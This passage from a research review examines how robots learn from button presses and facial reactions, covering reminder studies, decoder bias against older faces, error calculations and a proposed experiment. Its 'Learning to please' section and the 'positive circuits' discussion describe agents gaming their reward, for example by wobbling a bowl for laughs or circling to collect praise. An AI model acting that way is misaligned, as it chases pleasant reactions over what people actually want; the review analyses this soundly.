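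*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) raises the same question. After a first round of positive feedback, 54% of the people in one group and 47% in another increased their teaching efforts. By the fifth round, the shares had fallen to 29% and 27%. Some of those who did not increase their efforts may have been tired, while others may have reasonably concluded that the robot no longer needed their help.

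More feedback doesn't always produce a better robot either. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), agents showed trainers either how well they were performing or how uncertain they were. Agents that showed their uncertainty received the most feedback but performed worse. Showing performance led to substantially better agents.

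### Reminding people to give feedback

The simplest way to get more feedback is to ask for it. Candon tested this with 72 people who each played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot. Games lasted about a minute and a half, and players could press one key for "good job" and another for "bad job" during them. Participants knew that the robot wouldn't adapt during the session and that their feedback would improve its behaviour later.

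In games 3 and 4, the robot reminded participants once per game to give feedback. Half heard the reminder just before the robot first crossed to their side of the screen to help, and the other half heard it after the robot had gone back. The robot told some participants that feedback would make it a better player, and others that "we" would be a better team. Each of the four combinations of timing and wording had 18 participants, and Candon excluded one person who pressed continuously.

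In the ten seconds after the reminder, people who heard it before the visit pressed at a rate of 22 times a minute, compared with 12 for those who heard it afterwards. They also made their next press sooner, after 3.2 seconds instead of 6.4. Part of this could be due to what was happening in the game, so Candon also compared the two groups at the same point. When the early group heard its reminder, the late group was playing through the same stretch without one:

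| Same moment in the game | Presses per minute over the next 10 seconds | Time to next press |
|---|---|---|
| With a reminder | 22.3 | 3.2 seconds |
| Without a reminder | 6.9 | 12.2 seconds |

That is about 3.7 presses in ten seconds instead of 1.1. The two groups had already pressed at different rates in games 1 and 2, before any reminder, so Candon adjusted the analysis for four differences between participants, including how much they pressed in the tutorial.

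Over whole games, neither the timing nor the wording of the reminder made a significant difference. Participants averaged 8 presses a minute, and Candon thinks a full game diluted the effect. The reminder may also have brought forward some presses that people would have made anyway. It worked less well the second time. In the ten seconds after it, participants pressed at a rate of 20 a minute in game 3 and about 14 a minute in game 4. The team wording didn't lead to more presses, but people who heard it found the robot less annoying and felt their feedback was more helpful.

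A reminder prompts people to do more work. It could still save effort overall if the extra presses come when the robot has the most to learn, such as when it tries something new, so that the person can stop teaching sooner. The study couldn't test this because the robot didn't learn during the games. Candon also measured the amount of feedback people gave, but not its quality.

Still, a reminder needs no camera, decoder or calibration, and the presses that follow are much easier to interpret than a smile. A robot that reads faces should therefore have to outperform one that asks for feedback at a good moment, not just one that silently waits for presses.

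Competition is another way to improve teaching without reading trainers' facial expressions. In the museum study, agents whose trainers saw a leaderboard performed significantly better, and the best trainers benefited most.

### Reactions fade too

The recordings from the reminder study suggest that people frown and smile less at the end of a session than at the start, so their faces may not make up for the missing presses. Candon added up the activity of participants' facial muscles during the robot's visits to their side of the screen. The total was lower in games 5 and 6 than in games 3 and 4, and lower on the last visit of game 4 than on the first visit of game 3.

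The comparison is weaker because the robot's visits differed. It announced its first visit in games 3 and 4, but in games 5 and 6 it came over only after clearing its own side. A second dataset shows a similar trend. Forty people sat for six photographs taken by a robot, which told jokes or moved before each one. Their faces became slightly less active over the robot's 24 actions, although they became more active as each photograph approached. The overall trend was weak, and Candon calls the evidence preliminary.

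A robot calibrated to the strength of early reactions may therefore miss weaker ones later in the session. Lowering its detection threshold over time could catch these, but would also cause more false alarms when people are least willing to press a button to correct them.

### What faces add to people's own answers

A reaction can save effort by replacing an explicit answer, or by adding information so the person has to give fewer answers. *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reactions add information to answers people have already given.

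Each of the 194 participants played two online games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner while a webcam recorded them. In one game, the partner came over to help twice while enemies remained on its own side. In the other, it helped only after clearing its own side. The order of the games varied between participants. The researchers didn't ask participants to be expressive or tell them whether to treat the partner as a teammate or a rival.

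At the end, 116 people preferred the late help, 50 preferred the early help and 28 had no preference. The researchers then trained four standard types of classifier to predict these preferences. The simplest versions received only the answers to a survey after each game, with questions such as whether the partner was annoying and whether the participant liked its behaviour. Other versions also received measurements of the participant's gaze, head position and facial muscles. They tested each classifier on one person at a time, after training it on the other 193.

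They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

For "late help", precision is the share of the classifier's "late help" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of people who prefer late help that it correctly identifies. The researchers averaged F1 over the three possible answers, so the rare answers counted as much as the common one. A program that always predicted "late help" would be right 60% of the time, but its average F1 would be only 0.25 because its F1 for each of the other two answers would be 0.

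These are the best scores for each type of classifier:

| Classifier | Survey | Survey and reactions | Survey, reactions and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Adding reactions slightly improved three of the four classifiers. The context was information about the game, such as how long the partner spent on the participant's side, or about the participant, such as age and personality. The highest score, 0.60, came from combining survey answers and reactions with information about the game but not the participant.

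The gains may be smaller than they look, because each score is the best of several attempts. The paper describes four ways of using the survey answers and twenty ways of using the reactions. If the researchers tried every combination, the score from survey answers alone is the best of 4 attempts, and the score with reactions added is the best of 80. With only 194 people, some of those 80 attempts would probably beat the survey-only score by luck. The main text reports no significance test for the differences.

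Candon and colleagues conclude that context is important for interpreting reactions. That is plausible, but none of their classifiers received the survey and the game context without the reactions, so the context might have raised the scores just as much on its own.

The study also doesn't show that reactions save any effort. The classifiers used answers to 14 survey questions after each game to predict a preference that participants stated by answering one question. Asking that question would have been much less work. To test for savings, researchers could remove most of the survey and check whether the reactions made up for the missing answers.

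The camera was also a practical obstacle, because a robot that can't see someone's face won't reduce the number of presses that person has to make. The researchers excluded 166 of the 360 people they recruited, some because the webcam had captured too little.

### What researchers have measured

The table sorts the main studies by whether a robot used the signals live and whether anyone measured how much effort the teaching took. It includes the reminder study, which used no cue, for comparison.

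| Study | Signals | Use of the cue | People | Effort measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veeriah and colleagues, face valuing | Posed expressions and a button | Live learning | 1, well trained | Presses |
| Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, cup sorting | Teacher's presence and buttons | Live learning | 12 | Feedback given, words copied |
| DelPreto and colleagues, drilling | Brain signals and hand gestures | Live, without learning | 7 | Time per correction |
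| *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* | Faces and key presses | Offline | 498 | Presses |
| Candon and colleagues, preference study | Faces, gaze, head position and survey | Offline | 194 | No |
| Candon, PIE | Task actions and presses | Offline | 21 | No |
| *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* | Brain signals and preset reward | Recorded signals replayed | 12 | No |
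| Candon, reminders | Presses only | None | 71 | Presses, reported difficulty and distraction |

None of these studies measured teaching effort while untrained people taught a robot that learned live from their spontaneous expressions. Face valuing comes closest to showing that cues save effort, but its only user was trained and made the expressions deliberately.

In the cup-sorting study, ordinary participants spent less effort teaching because of how the robot chose when to call them over. This result is better evidence for well-timed requests for feedback than for reading cues. In the drilling study, trials took longer when the brain signal stopped the robot than when people interrupted it by gesture.

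The offline studies can't show whether people would have pressed less. Every version of PIE learned from the same recordings, whether or not it used the presses, so the participants' effort was the same for each. Candon argues that cues let robots use more feedback without adding to the person's burden. This may well be true of task actions, which people perform anyway, but the extra feedback saves effort only if the person can then do less teaching.

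Recordings could at least show how large a saving is possible. Researchers could remove presses at random from the data of the robot that uses both signals until it does only as well as the robot that uses every press and no cues. If the two match after 12 of 30 presses are removed, people could in principle have pressed 40% less. But people might not do so in practice, just as the museum visitors who thought their faces counted didn't press less.

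### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test would have untrained people teach a robot that learns as they go. The pizza task would suit it, with participants choosing their own preferences so that they have a reason to react. The experiment would compare three versions of the robot:

- one that learns from button presses and never asks for them
- one that also asks for feedback at well-chosen moments, such as just before it tries something new
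- one that does the same and also learns from people's spontaneous reactions

Comparing the last two would show what the reactions add. The researchers should film everyone, since people may behave differently in front of a camera. They shouldn't ask anyone to be expressive.

Each person would teach until the robot had made, say, two pizzas in a row without violating that person's preferences. The researchers would run this check with the camera off and the buttons disabled, so that a robot couldn't pass by noticing a frown and changing what it was doing. Because all three robots would have reached the same standard, the researchers could compare how much work each took to teach. They would count button presses, corrections and answers to the robot's questions, record the total time including calibration, and have participants fill in a workload questionnaire.

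*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) shows how to measure some of this. 26 people gave a robot demonstrations while it guided their teaching. The researchers recorded how long each person spent demonstrating and how many attempts failed. They also tested how well people taught a new task after teaching a similar one with the robot's guidance. The robot used only explicit feedback, so a similar study could supply the comparison group.

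The results should include everyone who took part, even people whose faces the decoder couldn't read, because a robot in a kitchen would have to work with them too. The museum researchers left 31 people out of their facial analysis for reasons such as a covered face, talking or chewing gum.

The experiment would also need many participants, because people differ so much in how often they press. In the reminder study, rates ranged from 0 to 160 presses a minute, and the average was twice the median. Suppose the standard deviation is as large as the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% drop in presses at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

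2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174 people

About 35 people would be enough if each person taught both of the robots being compared and their two press counts correlated at 0.8. Half would have to start with one robot and half with the other, since people tend to press less as time goes on, and everyone would have to teach the second robot a new preference.

One session per robot would still be too short. The person has to spend effort on calibration at the start, which makes the cues look less useful, but they also react most strongly while the robot is new, which makes the cues look more useful. Participants would have to come back several times before the researchers could tell whether the camera was saving them work.

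## How cues can bias what the robot learns

A robot that needs fewer presses saves the person work, but it may also learn something slightly different from what they want. How serious this is depends on whether the decoder's mistakes are noise or bias. Noise varies at random from one reading to the next. If the decoder reads a relaxed face as slightly pleased one moment and slightly annoyed the next, most of these mistakes cancel out over a few hundred readings. Bias goes in the same direction every time, so if the decoder takes someone's look of concentration for annoyance, averaging more readings doesn't correct the mistake.

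### When a biased cue stops helping

Suppose a person's true opinion of an action is the number θ. The decoder's noise has averaged out over many reactions, but a bias of b remains, so its estimate is θ + b. The robot also has n presses, each equal to θ plus independent noise with variance σ² (the average squared size of the noise). Their mean is θ + e, where the error e has variance σ²/n.

If the robot gives the cue a weight of w and the presses a weight of 1 − w, its estimate is off by

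w(θ + b) + (1 − w)(θ + e) − θ = wb + (1 − w)e

Squaring this gives w²b², (1 − w)²e² and a term that contains b × e. The last one averages to zero because e has no preferred direction, which leaves

average squared error = w²b² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

More presses shrink only the second part. With σ = 1 and b = 0.3, the errors are:

| Presses | Presses alone | Cue and presses, w = 0.5 | Best w | Cue and presses, best w |
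|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| 33 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

After 4 presses, giving the cue half the weight cuts the error to about a third of what the presses alone would give. After 100, it makes the error two and a half times as large. Including the cue increases the error beyond about 33 presses, and no number of further presses can bring the error below 0.5² × 0.3² = 0.0225.

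The best weight is where the slope of the error is zero, so 2wb² − 2(1 − w)σ²/n = 0. This gives

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²)

Dividing the top and bottom by b²/n turns this into k / (k + n), where k = σ²/b². Here k is about 11, so the cue should have as much influence as 11 presses, however long the camera has been running. Its weight should therefore shrink as presses accumulate. DQN-TAMER reduces the weight of human feedback with every step the robot takes, but in this calculation the cue loses weight only with presses about the same question. A hundred presses about the sauce should not reduce the weight of a frown at the cheese.

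A designer rarely knows the true bias, b, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If b is 0.3 but the designer assumes 0.1, the cue still gets half the weight after 100 presses, when it should get only a tenth. Assuming 0.6 gives the cue too little weight, but the robot's error after 4 presses is still only 0.10. In this model, any weight below twice the best one is better than ignoring the cue.

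### Expressive people count for more

The size of the bias varies from person to person, partly because some people show more on their faces. In the museum study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the decoder recognised 62% of approving presses from the control group and 79% from visitors who were competing and had been told to use their faces. If the robot scores decoded approval as +1 and decoded disapproval as −1, an approving press averages 0.24 (0.62 − 0.38) for the control group and 0.58 (0.79 − 0.21) for the second group. The robot would learn more than twice as much from the same opinion because the second group's faces were easier to read.

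The network was also biased in opposite directions in the two groups. In the control group, it recognised 69% of disapproving presses, and an action that received equal numbers of approving and disapproving presses would end up with a score of −0.07. In the other group, it recognised 75%, and the same action would get +0.04. These biases are small, but more recordings from the same people would not remove them.

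In a shared kitchen, such differences could decide whose preferences the robot follows. Suppose one person's smiles score 0.8 and those of three quieter housemates score 0.2 each. If the first person wants the cheese put on early and the others want it late, a robot that adds up the scores gets 0.8 for early and 0.6 for late, so it follows the one person over the other three every evening. If they pressed buttons instead, each person's feedback would count equally.

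### Decoders that misread older faces

A decoder reads some people's expressions less accurately because it learned from faces unlike theirs. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five publicly available expression decoders on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. All five were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 9 points.

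For a robot, which emotions a decoder confuses matters more than how many errors it makes in total. Two of the decoders were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs. They recognised more than 90% of young people's neutral faces but less than a third of older people's, and mistook 62% of older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones. The other three were trained on a different collection and mostly failed to recognise fear, disgust and anger. All five recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age.

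Suppose a pizza robot uses one of the AffectNet decoders and, like the maze robot in the DQN-TAMER study, counts sadness and anger as −1. When an older person is simply watching, the robot receives an average of −0.62 per reading. Giving every action the same penalty doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect a robot that looks only one step ahead, but it does affect one that adds up future rewards. If finishing the pizza takes three more steps and earns 1 point, carrying on is worth 1 − 3 × 0.62 = −0.86, so the robot would stop. With a younger person, the penalty is at most about 0.1 per step, and finishing is clearly worthwhile.

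A system that gives uncertain readings less weight may not avoid this problem, because in three of the five decoders, stated confidence was further from actual accuracy on older faces. In one, the average gap rose from 0.19 to 0.30. Wang used posed photographs rather than reactions to robots, so the size of these errors in a kitchen is unknown.

Training data can also link expressions to other characteristics. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that a very large image collection weakly but consistently associated men with anger and women with happiness. These are patterns in labelled images, not error rates, but a decoder trained on such data could learn to rate a woman's face as more approving than a man's with the same expression.

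### Reactions depend on what happened earlier

Even one person's reactions to the same action can change during a session. Candon and colleagues built the two REACT datasets partly to study this. REACT-Nao contains about 864 minutes of recordings of the 72 people who played Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot, and REACT-Shutter contains about 160 minutes of 40 people being photographed by a robot. Both include facial measurements, the robot's actions and the participants' evaluations of the robot.

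In both datasets, people's faces tended to become less active as the session went on. This fading biases what a robot learns when it tries its options in a fixed order. Suppose the pizza robot puts pepperoni on first for a week and cheese on first the next week. The person likes both equally, but their smiles average 0.8 in the first week and 0.4 in the second. The robot concludes that they prefer pepperoni first, and longer trials in the same order would not correct the error. Alternating the two options from pizza to pizza would spread the fading evenly between them.

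The game recordings have this problem because everyone saw the robot's two ways of helping in the same order. The researchers also measured total facial muscle activity, which doesn't distinguish smiles from frowns, so the recordings show that people reacted less, but we can't tell from them whether people were less pleased.

Most decoders use only a single image or a short stretch of video. Candon and colleagues recommend that decoders take the history of the interaction into account, but they did not build such a decoder or test whether it would improve learning.

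### Learning to please

The decoder's mistakes described so far come from the person and the software. A robot that earns reward for pleasant reactions can make these mistakes worse, because it chooses the actions that produce the reactions. If the decoder scores an action too highly, the robot repeats it. The robot that wobbles the mushroom bowl to get laughs is an extreme case, but this also happens with ordinary actions.

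Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions that the person likes equally, and the decoder's bias varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the biases follow a normal distribution, the decoder overrates the highest-scoring action by about 0.46 on average. With only two actions, the figure is 0.17. A robot with more freedom to experiment is therefore more likely to find an action that scores well only because of the decoder's bias.

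The photography robot's actions included telling jokes and telling the person to smile. It chose its actions at random, with some more likely than others, and did not learn from the results. If it had been rewarded for smiles, it might well have learned to ask for them more than anything else. But a smile given on request does not show that the person likes the photograph, and repeated requests may irritate them.

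Whether pleasing people biases what a robot learns depends on the robot's purpose. A chess companion robot earned reward for improving a child's mood, and because it was meant to be supportive, a happier child counted as success. Gordon and colleagues built their language tutor to teach Spanish, so raising the scores based on children's facial expressions was not enough. A robot tutor can read every expression correctly and still learn to entertain more and teach less.

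Button presses offer some protection, since an amused person can still press "bad job". But people may also press "good job" because they are enjoying themselves. Amusement would then bias the presses and the social cues in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

### Presses have biases too

The calculation with σ and b assumed that the presses were right on average, but several studies suggest otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, using a mouse to send positive or negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of the training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the imbalance.

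Some participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people felt bad about criticising her, or stopped doing so because she didn't visibly respond. Participants could also attach a message to an object, and 15 of the 18 praised the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf. They were probably telling Sophie what to pick up next, but the program counted this as praise for what she had already done.

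How strongly people lean towards praise depends on the setting. In the museum study, only 52% of the presses were positive. By contrast, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing Tetris terribly.

Too much praise can stop a robot from finishing its task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the problem "positive circuits". If a trainer's feedback is positive on average, an agent that looks far ahead can collect more of it by going in circles than by reaching a goal that ends the session. TAMER avoids this by looking only one step ahead. Knox and Stone also had some success letting the task continue after each goal, so that reaching the goal didn't cut off later praise.

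A designer could also remove positive feedback, as in face valuing, where the only button was for disapproval. Systems that use ErrPs usually do the same, because the brain signal marks only errors. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that these systems have still learned, but warns that an agent gets less information without praise, which might make complex tasks harder to learn.

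Presses depend on history as well. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After each step, they rated the dog on a scale from −50 to 50. During the first two walks, some saw a bad dog that went straight through the forbidden squares, some saw one that took a safe detour, and some saw one that took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. These were the average ratings of its first step:

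| Earlier behaviour | Rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The trainers were judging the step against what they had come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues describe such judgments with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the value of what the robot usually does in that state. Suppose crossing the squares is worth 0, the detour 0.5 and the best route 1. For a dog that always crosses, the detour has an advantage of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and earns praise. For a dog that already takes the best route, the detour's advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and it earns criticism. A robot that treats each press as a fixed score for the action would mix the early praise for the detour with the later criticism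 of it. The researchers built a learning algorithm, COACH, that interprets feedback as advantage instead, and used it to teach a real robot five behaviours.

If the presses have a bias p of their own, the average squared error becomes

(wb + (1 − w)p)² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

With 100 presses and p = 0.2, the presses alone give an error of 0.05. Adding a cue with a bias of 0.3 and equal weight raises the error to 0.065. If the cue's bias is −0.3 instead, the two biases nearly cancel and the error drops to 0.005. A decoder that wrongly classifies concentration as annoyance could therefore reduce the error from polite presses, but only by luck. When politeness makes people both smile and press "good job", the biases have the same sign and don't cancel.

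### Calibrating the decoder to the person

The simplest correction is to subtract a person's average score from each new reading and divide the result by how much their scores usually vary. A small smile from a quiet housemate then counts as much as a broad smile from an expressive one. Park and colleagues' storytelling robot similarly measured whether a child's face was more active than usual for that child, although it used no explicit feedback. The method can mislead the robot when someone dislikes most of what it does, because their average expression is then one of displeasure, and subtracting it makes that displeasure look neutral.

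Using a person's own feedback to interpret their face avoids this. Face valuing, a fused system, does so, but its only user posed the expressions. Personal calibration has also worked live with brain signals. Kim and colleagues trained a separate ErrP decoder for each person who commanded their robot by gesture. PIE fits a separate β to each person's presses and task actions. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that fitting β to the person can reduce the damage from some biases, but β describes how unreliable someone's choices are, not the direction of a decoder's bias.

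Calibrating to a group takes less data from each user. Wang kept most of each decoder unchanged and refitted only its last layer, which turns facial features into a verdict. Decoders refitted on 36 young people were 11 to 21 points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. When they were refitted on 36 older people instead, the gap was at most 4 points. Refitting on a mixed group of 18 young and 18 older people gave most of the same improvement for older faces. The test used other people from the same set of studio photographs, so it may overstate how well this would work at home. No robot learned from the results.

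### Learning a bias term for each person

A robot could also estimate b, a person's bias, directly by averaging the difference between their press and their reaction whenever both concern the same action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a more general method, in which the designer compares a person's feedback with a reference set of examples whose correct scores are known, then applies the estimated bias to that person's later feedback.

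The correction is useful only if it carries over to something new. Suppose reactions to the early cheese average 0.5 and the presses for it average 0.2. The robot estimates a bias of 0.3 and subtracts it from the reactions, which leaves 0.2. This is the same as the average of the presses, so the reactions have added no information. If the person then reacts to the olives without pressing anything, subtracting 0.3 may help, provided that the decoder misreads those reactions in the same way. But people press mostly when they feel strongly, and the decoder's bias could be different for the minor complaints that never lead to a press.

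The estimate also needs a fair amount of data. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, 25 pairs give a standard error of 0.2, which is not much smaller than the bias itself, and 100 pairs give 0.1. No system in the studies described here has both combined spontaneous facial reactions with presses and learned such a bias term for each person.

### Checking cues against presses the robot hasn't used

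A designer can set some presses aside and test whether adding the cue helps the robot predict them. If it doesn't, the cue should have no weight. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* describes a test of this kind. Forty people talked to a social robot about recipes and pressed a button after each exchange to say whether it had made a mistake. They reported mistakes in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges. The researchers trained several decoders on video of some participants and tested them on others.

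None of the decoders did better than guessing. The best had an AUC of 0.48, where AUC is the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen correct exchange. Guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of decoder reached 0.78 on internet clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the method could work when facial expressions were clear enough. Seventeen human raters watched 20 of the robot conversations without sound and were right 56% of the time. They would have been right 70% of the time if they had always answered "no mistake".

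If the designers had trusted the result from the internet clips, they might have given the cue substantial weight in conversations where it was useless. The researchers ran this check afterwards, as in the museum study. Neither study tested a robot that regularly checked its own decoder and lowered the cue's weight when the decoder failed.

The check would be slow in a single household. With σ = 1, the robot would have to set aside about 44 presses to distinguish a bias of 0.3 from zero by two standard errors, which is more than many people would make in several evenings. The check would also miss any bias that the presses share, including politeness.

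### Showing the person what the robot inferred

The robot could instead tell the person what it has concluded: "I think you like the pepperoni on before the cheese. Is that right?" One answer can correct a conclusion drawn from many misread faces. It can also expose a bias that presses and reactions share, because the person is judging the preference rather than the robot's performance. A polite person may still say yes even if the robot is wrong, so asking "Which do you want first?" might be safer.

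The experiment with Sophie suggests that people already try to work out how a robot interprets them. Many participants stopped attaching messages to objects because doing so "did not seem to be working". The program did ignore which object they had chosen, though nobody had told them this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that robots should communicate more of their internal state so that people can adapt their teaching.

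People could change their facial cues as they adapt to the robot. Someone who learns that it treats their frown of concentration as a complaint may start to control their face, which would make the cue another deliberate signal that takes effort. Showing them only the inferred preference, without the expressions behind it, would reduce that risk but make the mistake harder to trace. No study of the fused systems described here has tested either display, with or without the expressions, on spontaneous reactions.
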